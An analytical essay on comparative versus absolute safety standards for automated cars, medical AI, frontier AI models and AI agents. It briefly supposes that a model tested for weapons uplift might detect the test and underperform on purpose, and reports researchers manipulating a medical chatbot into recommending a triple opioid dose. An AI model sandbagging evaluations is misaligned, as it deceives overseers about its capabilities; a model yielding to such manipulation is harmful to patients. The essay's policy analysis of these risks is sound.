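European, British and UN rules mostly compare an automated car with a human driver, but they differ on which driver, and many add fixed requirements that don't depend on how well people drive. American federal law sets no driving standard that an automated car must meet before it goes on sale. Lawmakers have not adopted the public's demand for cars four or five times as safe as human drivers. Standards for medical AI also vary. One system had to reach fixed targets, one had to match doctors' results, and one entered use largely because it agreed with doctors.

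### Germany: less harm than people, or no harm at all

Germany's ethics commission used the simplest form of the comparative standard. To be licensed, automated vehicles had to promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission set no minimum improvement, so a car 1% safer than human drivers would qualify. It also thought that a society might have a duty to introduce automated driving if this would prevent harm, although it doubted that the law should ever force people to use it.

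Some of the commission's other conditions go beyond a comparison with human drivers. Manufacturers must keep improving cars they have already delivered, where possible and reasonable, a requirement that resembles ALARP. The commission also considers automated driving unacceptable if a cyberattack could do enough harm to permanently destroy people's confidence in road transport. This is an absolute limit, though not a numerical one, and a good average crash record would not satisfy it.

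The commission could only advise. Germany's binding 2022 regulation is much harder to classify, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025), which compares German, British, EU and UN rules. One paragraph requires the authorities to revoke a permit if they cannot rule out hazards to life and limb, a condition no car on a public road could meet. Another paragraph allows the general risk typical of local traffic, and an annex calls for tests showing that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones.

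A lawyer could therefore read the same regulation as requiring no risk, no more risk than human driving, or less risk than human driving. A company whose car was exactly as safe as human drivers might have to go to court to find out whether it had complied.

### The careful and competent driver

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car while a person stays ready to take over. According to the regulation's introduction, as reproduced by MarkLines, the system "shall not endanger the safety" of its occupants or anyone else on the road. Taken literally, this is an absolute standard that allows no risk.

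The detailed requirements are more realistic. In the copy on the legal database Lexploria, some set fixed numbers, such as a minimum gap of 26.7 metres behind another vehicle at 60 kilometres per hour. Where the regulation gives no specific rule for avoiding a collision, the system must do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver could". The regulation also accepts that some collisions are unavoidable.

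Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares automated vehicles with nearly the same driver. They must travel to an "acceptably safe standard", which the government must define in safety principles. Nolte and colleagues report that those principles must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic offences, and it makes it a crime for companies to give false or misleading information about safety, the problem that arose with Cruise.

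The careful driver in the British test is a stricter baseline than the average driver but, like the sober, attentive driver in Waymo's tests, has no measured crash rate. The test is therefore comparative in form, but officials can't apply it by comparing crash rates. They have to judge how a careful driver would behave in a given situation and whether the car does the same. A court asks a similar question when it decides whether a driver in a crash was negligent.

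### The EU's optional number

EU rules for fully automated vehicles cover shuttles in a defined area, trips between fixed hubs, and self-parking cars. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a risk is unreasonable if it is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations. Nolte and colleagues attribute the careful-driver definition to this regulation as well, but the definition published in 2022 omits the word "carefully". Careful drivers appear only in an annex, among the evidence a manufacturer should consider when setting its own criteria for acceptable risk.

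The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objected to letting manufacturers set those criteria and wanted public authorities to set the acceptable level of safety. The objection is good, because a company that chooses both the test and the pass mark has a reason to choose easy ones. An approval authority still reviews the company's argument but has no binding number to hold the company to.

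The regulation suggests a rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation in a footnote. British regulators once allowed the same total for all the systems of an aircraft, and it is 100 times looser than aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure. At 30 miles per hour, it equals 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, about a third of the 2013 American rate. A manufacturer would need about 900 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles met that rate.

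The footnote derives the figure from accident data on European buses, coaches, trucks and cars, so it is another fixed limit that began as a comparison. Because the limit is a rate per hour, it allows slow vehicles more deaths per mile. A shuttle that averages 10 miles per hour could kill 1 person per 100 million miles and still meet it, three times the rate allowed for a car that averages 30. A manufacturer may use a different measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable.

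The binding numbers in the regulation concern particular manoeuvres. If another vehicle cuts in front of an automated car, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is at least:

v ÷ (2β) + ρ + τ ÷ 2

Here v is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, and β is the car's maximum deceleration, normally 6 metres per second squared. The car has ρ = 0.1 seconds to start braking, and the brakes take τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour, the formula gives 1.64 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

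People cannot react in a tenth of a second. Elsewhere, the same regulation gives approaching traffic 1.5 seconds to react when an automated car pulls out. A driver with that reaction time who began to respond only at the cut-in would need about 3.0 seconds to avoid the crash. The EU therefore requires the computer to prevent some crashes that such a driver could not, even though its definition of unreasonable risk requires only that the car be no worse than people overall.

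Fixed requirements can also measure the wrong thing. Under the EU rule, if a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction and the car cannot avoid a collision, it must slow by at least 20 kilometres per hour before impact. The Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, a reduction of about 18 kilometres per hour, so it would have failed if the rule were read literally. A car that slowed from 25 to 12 miles per hour, a reduction of about 21 kilometres per hour, would have passed, although it would have hit the child at twice the speed. A test at a set starting speed avoids this problem, but it does not reward a car for approaching slowly.

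### What makes a risk unreasonable?

Nearly all these rules rely on the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk", which can refer to either standard. The EU defines it by comparison with manual driving, while American regulators apply it to particular faults. Suppose a car is 30% safer than human drivers but sometimes fails to detect cyclists at dusk, a fault that a software update would fix. Its risk is reasonable under the EU's definition, but an American regulator could still order a recall.

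The draft UN rules that a working party approved in January 2026 include both standards. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a system must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver. The first requirement would add nothing if "unreasonable" meant only "worse than a careful driver", as it does in Regulation 157. The natural reading is that a car as good as a careful driver can still carry a risk its maker should have removed.

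Nolte and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to missing definitions. None of the texts they reviewed defines "safety" or "risk", although the UN and EU regulations define when a risk is unreasonable. It is therefore unclear whether harm means only injuries and deaths or also traffic violations and blocked streets. Regulation 157 also does not specify that its careful driver faces the conditions in which the car will operate, so a company might compare the car's motorway driving in good weather with human driving in general. The EU definition does not allow that comparison.

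The review found the British Act the most consistent of the texts because it explicitly allows some risk and requires the government to decide how much. But in 2025 the government had not yet issued the detailed rules, and consistency is harder to maintain once those are written.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, with support from Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions of the rules. One is binding on countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan. The other is a template for countries such as the United States and China, which decide for themselves whether to make it law.

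UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but the binding version, which will become Regulation 185, will take longer. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object to it, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

The rules contain few numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft template set no quantitative performance requirements. The template did say that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". This would be a limit of zero collisions if read as an absolute standard, but it is achievable as a rule about fault, which would not count a crash in which another driver hits a stationary car.

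The manufacturer has to present a safety case, submit its safety management to audits and report serious events once the cars are on the road, rather than pass a standard test. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely on these requirements more than on pass/fail criteria.

The manufacturer also decides what a careful and competent driver is. A proposed explanation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each company describe how it applies the concept. It could model a reference driver, set out how a good driver behaves, or combine methods, and no approach would count as better than another. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a similar proposal that Britain had made in May 2026. This flexibility is sensible while nobody knows the best method. But two companies could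 meet the same rule with very different levels of safety, and an authority would have to notice if one had chosen a driver who is easy to match.

The United States has no approval stage for vehicles. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective. Those standards govern the vehicle, and no federal safety rule covers automated driving itself. If a car has a dangerous defect, the regulator can order a recall. The requirement for objective standards makes it hard to adopt the UN approach, because two engineers might disagree about whether a system is "as good as a careful driver". Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't write the UN text into its regulations.

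American officials have been changing the rules in other ways:

- In December 2025 the federal regulator asked for comments on how 81 existing vehicle standards apply to new designs, in NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025).
- In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand the regulator's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace the current state-by-state rules.
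- By July the administration was working on requirements for how automated cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).
- The Department of Transportation has also proposed letting highly automated cars do without a brake pedal, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports.

The requirements for behaviour matter most here because they could become the country's first federal standard for automated driving. Dropping the requirement for a brake pedal removes an obstacle to new designs but doesn't specify how safe they must be.

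Suppose that average drivers kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles, careful drivers kill 40% fewer than average, and a hypothetical car kills 20% fewer than average, or 0.87. The table shows how much the choice of rule would matter for this car if officials turned each test into a limit on deaths.

| Rule | Limit (deaths per 100 million miles) | Result for the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German ethics commission | 1.09 | Passes |
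| EU definition of unreasonable risk | 1.09 | Passes |
| EU footnote, at 30 miles per hour | 0.33 | Fails, but the figure is optional |
| UN and British careful driver | 0.65 | Fails |
| US federal law | None | Can go on sale, subject to recalls |

### IDx-DR: fixed targets

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration allowed to make a diagnostic decision without a doctor interpreting the images. The evidence came from a trial by Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company that makes IDx-DR, and his colleagues. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites.

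The system had to meet two fixed targets. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it detects, had to be above 85% and was 87.2%. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, had to be above 82.5% and was 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below the target.

The researchers compared the system's answers with those of a specialist centre in Wisconsin, which graded more detailed images of the same eyes. The centre's grades were close to the truth about each patient, so the researchers could measure the system's errors without comparing it with doctors, and it did not have to outperform them.

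The fixed target kept the standard from falling to the level of poor existing care. A comparison with doctors would probably have been easier to pass. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly had found only about a third to three-quarters of the cases that this kind of grading reveals. A system that found 75% would have roughly matched the best of these results while missing about twice as many patients as IDx-DR did. Many people with diabetes never have the eye examination they need, so the system could also have been compared with no examination, but almost any test would look good against that baseline.

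Mistakes by IDx-DR are also easier to correct than mistakes by a car. Patients it flags see an eye specialist, who can find that nothing is wrong. If it misses the disease, the patient should be tested again a year later, and the disease usually progresses slowly. But the second test may not catch the mistake, because the same software may miss the same kind of damage again.

### MASAI: no worse than two radiologists

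In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, which gave researchers a measured human baseline. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists still decided whom to call back, so the trial tested people working with AI and cannot show how the AI would perform alone.

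The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at the screening, and others grew quickly afterwards. The trial was a non-inferiority test, so it only had to show that AI-supported screening did not raise the rate by more than 20%.

*The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026:

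| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its 20% margin but did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. At the upper end of the confidence interval, AI-supported screening would lead to about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

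Accepting that possibility makes sense only if the AI brings some other benefit. With it, the radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do and found more cancers at screening (338 against 262), though some of the extra cancers may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. A health service short of radiologists could reasonably decide that these benefits justify the risk. A regulator considering a system that saved no work would have less reason to accept a margin as wide as 20%.

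### Utah: agreement with doctors

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system can renew drugs in that class by itself and refer difficult cases to a doctor.

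This is staged permission, but the first stage is short. Even if doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be about 1.2%. A system that made one serious error per 1,000 renewals would have a 78% chance of getting through the stage without one. The check can catch a system that is badly wrong about a whole class of drugs, such as one that ignores a common interaction, but it would probably miss one that is only occasionally dangerous.

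The main evidence beforehand came from the company, which compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care cases. Their treatment plans agreed in all but four cases (99.2%). They gave the same main diagnosis in only 81%, so the plans often matched even when the diagnoses did not. Urgent care also differs from renewing prescriptions. A sore throat requires a new decision about a short illness, while a renewal depends on noticing that a patient's kidneys have got worse or that another doctor has added a drug that interacts with the old one.

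Researchers at the security firm Mindgard soon reported that they had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into recommending triple the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin. Their result shows a kind of failure that 500 ordinary cases could not reveal, because none of those patients was trying to deceive the software. It does not show that the renewal system would have prescribed OxyContin, which the pilot excludes.

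### What explains the choice

Vehicle rules refer to human drivers because governments have counted road deaths for decades and know how dangerous ordinary driving is. The rules also set fixed requirements because nobody can undo a crash. A rule about braking for pedestrians lets an authority find a dangerous fault on a test track long before it appears in crash statistics.

Liability helps explain why the rules use a careful human driver as the benchmark, not just any human driver. The German commission held that responsibility moves from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the decisions. Courts already judge motorists by what a careful driver would have done, so a careful-driver rule lets a government apply roughly the same test when it licenses a manufacturer. The United States can do without advance approval partly because recalls and lawsuits follow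 a failure, though they come too late to protect the first victims.

In medicine, the choice of standard depends mainly on whether anyone can find out the right answer independently. Detailed images could show whether a patient had retinopathy, so IDx-DR could be tested against a fixed target. In the MASAI trial, doctors could not investigate every woman with a clear mammogram to check for missed cancers, but researchers could count the cancers that appeared later in each group. The radiologists also remained responsible for the decisions and could overrule the AI, which made it safer to run the comparison on real patients.

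Liability doesn't explain why IDx-DR and the Utah system faced different standards. Both companies carry malpractice insurance for their systems, yet IDx-DR had to meet accuracy targets, while the Utah system began with evidence of agreement. Insurance pays patients after an error and gives the company a reason to be careful, but it provides no measure of how often errors occur for a regulator to use.

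Agreement with doctors is a poor substitute for a measured baseline of their errors. If doctors wrongly renew 3 prescriptions in 100 and the AI copies every decision, agreement is perfect but the AI is also wrong 3% of the time. If the AI correctly refuses those three, agreement falls to 97%, so it looks worse even though it makes fewer errors. Utah could learn more by randomly assigning renewals to the AI or to doctors and counting the patients who come to harm. If doctors made one serious error per 1,000 renewals, each group would need more than 90,000 renewals for the doctors to make about as many serious errors as there were interval cancers under standard reading in the MASAI trial.

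## Which standard can apply to AI models that might cause a catastrophe?

Utah could find out whether its AI system is safer than doctors by counting the patients each harms. Nobody can make that comparison for the worst things a general-purpose AI model might do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

Society accepts that people sometimes make mistakes when they drive, read mammograms or renew prescriptions, because they have good reasons to do these things. Helping strangers build weapons is not a legitimate job, so there is no accepted human rate to compare a model with. If a regulator set one by measuring how often virologists answer suspicious questions, it would miss most of the danger, because a rate doesn't account for the number of requests. Suppose virologists would help 1 in 10,000 of the people who ask, and 100 people a year dare to ask. They would help one person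 every 100 years. An equally careful model that received 100,000 such requests a year would help ten people every year.

A good record is weak evidence of safety when one rare event can outweigh all the benefits, as with a fleet of cars that might receive a faulty update. Suppose a model saves 5,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research but adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. It causes 10,000 expected deaths a year, twice as many as it prevents. But there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without the pandemic, and the model will then appear only to have saved lives.

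### Marginal risk

Developers often replace the human baseline with *marginal risk*, the risk that a new model adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. This is still a comparative standard, but its baseline is what an attacker could do without the model.

Researchers can test part of this directly. In a 2024 RAND experiment, some teams planned a biological attack with only the internet, while others also had a language model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were. Later models helped more in trials by Anthropic, which makes Claude. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores for their laboratory protocols by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic judged the next model,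 Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and were reported without confidence intervals, so the true figures could be above or below 2. A model might also detect such a test and give less help than it could.

The result depends on which existing tools count as the baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a model with "tools available in 2021", before the company released ChatGPT. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Both baselines are fixed. If a developer instead compared each new model with the tools on the market at the time, the baseline would rise with every release.

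Ziosi and colleagues warned that risk can build up this way. Suppose that each new model adds 10% to the risk left by the last one, and that regulators consider 10% acceptable. After ten releases, the total risk is:

1.1¹⁰ = 2.6 times the original

If a rule allows each AI model to be 10% riskier than the one before it, and every release uses the full allowance, the risk after 20 releases is 6.7 times the original, even though every release passed. A rule that capped risk at 20% above the original would stop the second release, which would be 21% above it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls the moving baseline a "slippery slope" and warns that it could lead to exponential growth in risk.

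This calculation assumes that nobody improves the defences between releases. If defenders cut the risk by 10% after each release, ten releases leave it about 10% lower than at the start. Such cuts are more plausible for hacking than for biology, because engineers can often fix software faster than governments can build physical defences against a disease.

### When a rival has already released a similar model

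A fixed baseline becomes outdated. Suppose anyone can already download a model that gives attackers 95% of the help a new model would. Withholding the new model denies attackers only the remaining 5%, and everyone else loses the benefits.

Developers have written this argument into their policies. According to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic used to have a similar clause, under which it might lower its own safeguards in such a case because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

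Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels", which was an absolute standard, though without a number. In February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its current protections against misuse for weapons. The second, stricter list contains what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It has promised to follow that list if it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same.

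Its reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused and the others didn't, the least careful would set the pace of development. Google DeepMind similarly says its 2025 framework would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", as quoted by Anterola and colleagues.

The argument is good when an equally dangerous model is already free to download, because nobody can recall it. It is weaker when a rival's model runs only on the rival's servers, since the rival could still withdraw it or add safeguards. The two models also have to be similar in the dangerous ability, because a model that writes equally good essays may be much less useful to someone making a weapon.

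The argument can also be circular. Suppose two companies each have a model that would add a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe if released alone, but almost nothing if the other were already public. Each can truthfully say that its release will hardly matter if its rival goes ahead. Both then release their models, and neither accepts responsibility for the 1 in 1,000 risk. A government with authority over both companies can block both releases, so for a regulator the argument covers only models it cannot control, such as foreign ones and those people have already downloaded. Anthropic thinks the best way to apply its stricter list would probably be through outside bodies that govern all the relevant developers.

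### Capability thresholds

Most developers also use *capability thresholds*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of 12 companies, defines these as levels at which an ability "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". Developers use them as a proxy for a limit on risk because testers can measure a model's abilities more easily than its likelihood of causing a catastrophe.

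The table shows the lower thresholds of the three companies. Google DeepMind's wording is from September 2025.

| Company | Biological weapons | Hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | None |
| OpenAI | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats | Can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or find and exploit useful software flaws |
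| Google DeepMind | Helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Helps with "high impact" attacks enough to cause the same |

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), the company now begins a proportionate assessment when a risk becomes significant, before a model reaches the critical level.

In April 2026 the differences between companies had practical consequences. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as reaching the company's threshold for hacking and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same test of hacking ability, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because the policy had no threshold for hacking. Anthropic chose to restrict the model to selected organisations, though its policy did not require this.

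Vaguely worded thresholds also cause trouble. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapon used to be the ability to "significantly help" teams such as those backed by experts. In April 2026 the company conceded that, read literally, "many models already" gave such help, but said that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. By July it had rewritten the threshold so that a model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording is clearer, and the old wording may have been a mistake. But if a company can rewrite its own threshold after its models have arguably reached it, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company is correcting an error or loosening its standard.

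A capability threshold also doesn't specify how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming Astra model had reached "Critical", its highest level for hacking. Models in the Astra line were on public sale by December, so possibly reaching that level did not prevent a sale. Whether the sale was safe depends on the safeguards, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic's stricter list calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". "More likely" is a comparison, so a threshold that looks absolute can still depend on a comparative test with no numerical limit.

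### What counts as a catastrophe

American state law does contain numbers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate developers of the most capable models, cover risks that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Some companies describe the harm they want to prevent in their own terms:

| Source | Harm |
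| --- | --- |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic | Harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" |

Anthropic handles its duties under SB 53 in separate documents because its own definition differs so much from the law's. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit California and EU law.

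None of these definitions sets a limit on risk, because each specifies how severe the harm must be but gives no numerical probability. SB 53 covers only a "foreseeable and material risk" of such harm, and its definition doesn't determine which models a company may release. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. A company can therefore comply more easily by promising less.

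Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the promises in 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. On risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept, every company scored below 25%. None described a process for choosing its tolerance or stated it as a probability combined with a severity.

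The study graded written commitments, so a company could be more careful than its score suggests. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. But anyone can check the main finding by searching the frameworks for a probability. That finding explains why outsiders cannot hold these companies to an absolute standard.

### Proposals for absolute limits

Raman and colleagues argue that some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits. They want developers to leave a margin of safety, especially for models that anyone will be able to download. For example, a developer could set a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert. If the confidence interval for a model's effect overlaps the limit, they recommend a larger study before concluding that the model is safe. Yet a model crosses their threshold for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons if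 it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the scientific literature. This threshold still measures marginal risk, but against sources that do not change with each new model. They chose it partly because they did not trust estimates of how likely an attack is.

Anterola and colleagues try to calculate the harm itself. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year (N) by the chance of success (P) and the harm per success (h). The harm that AI adds is the difference between the totals with and without it:

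added harm = Σ (N × P × h with AI) − Σ (N × P × h without AI)

They then multiply the result by a factor for how freely people can use the model. The factor is 1 for public access, lower for access limited to vetted customers, and can be higher for a downloadable model.

For hacking, the researchers start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. To bring this below $1 billion, a company would have to cut dangerous use to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The researchers chose many of the inputs themselves and left out the help that AI gives to defenders. About 73% of the total comes from phishing and other common crimes, which rarely cause $1 billion of damage in one incident, so the total is a poor measure of catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines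 it.

The proposed minimum threshold for hacking is based on a test rather than on dollar amounts. The test uses a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if it could complete the whole attack even once within a fixed amount of computing. No model from before 2026 had managed this, but GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. An auditor could repeat the test, which makes the rule much easier to enforce than a limit in dollars.

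They also propose a limit on how fast AI speeds up its own development. A model would cross it if it speeds AI progress up to at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months. That is 12 months of extra progress, (5 − 1) × 3, the same as under Anthropic's threshold of doubling the pace for a year. They estimate that progress at Anthropic up to Mythos Preview ran at 2.7 times the trend. Such a limit is measurable, but it can show an acceleration only after it has happened.

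Anterola and colleagues could not set a threshold for biological weapons because sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can check an estimate of N, P or h. Hacking is common enough that researchers can correct a bad estimate by comparing it with real attacks.

### Can a probability carry a legal limit?

Suppose a law allowed a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe. If regulators demanded the kind of proof they could demand for car crashes, a developer would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that its model complied, so the rule would amount to a ban.

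The law could accept expert estimates instead, but small disagreements about each step of an attack can produce very different estimates of the total risk. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, all of which have to succeed. If one group of experts gives each stage a 30% chance, the whole attack has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of succeeding. If another group says 50%, the chance is 1 in 64, which is 21 times as high. A legal limit of 1 in 1,000 per attempt would permit the model under the first estimate and forbid it under the second, and no experiment could settle which estimate was right. The result also depends on whether the calculation includes alternative ways to complete a stage. If attackers have three independent ways to get through a stage, each with a 30% chance, their chance of getting through it is 66%.

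Engineers can estimate the chance of a rare disaster by breaking it down into smaller failures and estimating the chance of each, as an American study of nuclear reactor safety did in 1975. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this method works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which they cannot do for a model that people use for almost anything. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but researchers do not agree on what that is.

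Estimates can still support a legal decision when every plausible value leads to the same answer. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, the added harm from public access is about $14 billion, and if it costs $1 trillion, the added harm is $136 billion. Both are far above $1 billion, so uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime would not change a decision against unrestricted access, although errors in the other inputs might. This uncertainty matters much more for vetted customers, because the company would have to cut dangerous use to 7.4% of the public level if cybercrime costs $100 billion and to 0.74% if it costs $1 trillion. A court would have little basis for choosing between those limits.

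A probability is therefore more useful as a target for the people who write the rules than as a test that each model has to pass. A legislature could choose the target, and a regulator could turn it into requirements that auditors can check, such as a score on a hacking test or how often testers get past the safeguards. Aviation authorities did something similar when they judged software by how carefully companies had developed it. But nobody can prove that the requirements achieve the target, so the requirements need a generous margin.

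The target should also cover all models together. If 50 models each add an independent 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, the total yearly chance is about 1 in 200. Companies are poorly suited to choose this target, because they profit from the models while everyone shares the danger. In a survey that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

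The US government has begun to intervene in model releases without publishing a comparative or an absolute standard. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials compare new models with existing ones or hold them to a fixed limit, or whether they treat companies with equally dangerous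 models alike.

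## How would each standard apply to AI agents that act on their own?

AI agents mostly do work that people already do, so a regulator can compare them with a human baseline, which was missing for models that might help someone build a weapon. Suppose a company's engineers make 20,000 changes a month to live computer systems, for example by installing updates or editing settings. One change in 10,000 causes a serious outage, so there are two a month. An AI agent causes a serious outage only once in 50,000 changes, but because it is fast and cheap, the company has it make a million changes a month, which cause 20 outages.

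| Rule | Limit | Agent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparative standard, per change | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | Passes |
| Absolute standard, per change | 1 in 100,000 (for example) | 1 in 50,000 | Fails |
| Cap on total harm | 2 outages a month | 20 outages a month | Fails |

The agent would pass the comparative standard even if the rule-maker demanded an 80% improvement. It would also pass a looser absolute limit, such as 1 in 20,000. Neither standard accounts for the million changes.

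A cap of two outages a month would let the agent make 100,000 changes, five times as many as the engineers made while causing the same harm. To make a million changes under that cap, it could fail no more than once in 500,000. The company could also reduce the harm from each outage by trying every change on a tenth of its machines first and withdrawing the bad ones. Twenty of these smaller outages would do about as much harm as two full ones.

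As with the taxis that attracted extra trips, the value of the cap depends on what the extra changes are for. If the agent had only taken over the engineers' 20,000 changes, outages would have fallen from 2 a month to 0.4. The other 980,000 changes cause another 19.6 outages a month. If those changes are cosmetic, the cap prevents a lot of harm and little of value is lost. If they are security fixes, and more than about one in 54,000 prevents something as bad as an outage, they outweigh the 18 additional outages and the cap would do more harm than good.

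### What counts as one action?

The agent's good record per change may be misleading. Suppose it splits its work into small steps and needs 50 changes to finish a job that an engineer finishes with one. Its million changes then complete the same 20,000 jobs as before, and it causes an outage once every 1,000 jobs, ten times as often as the engineers do.

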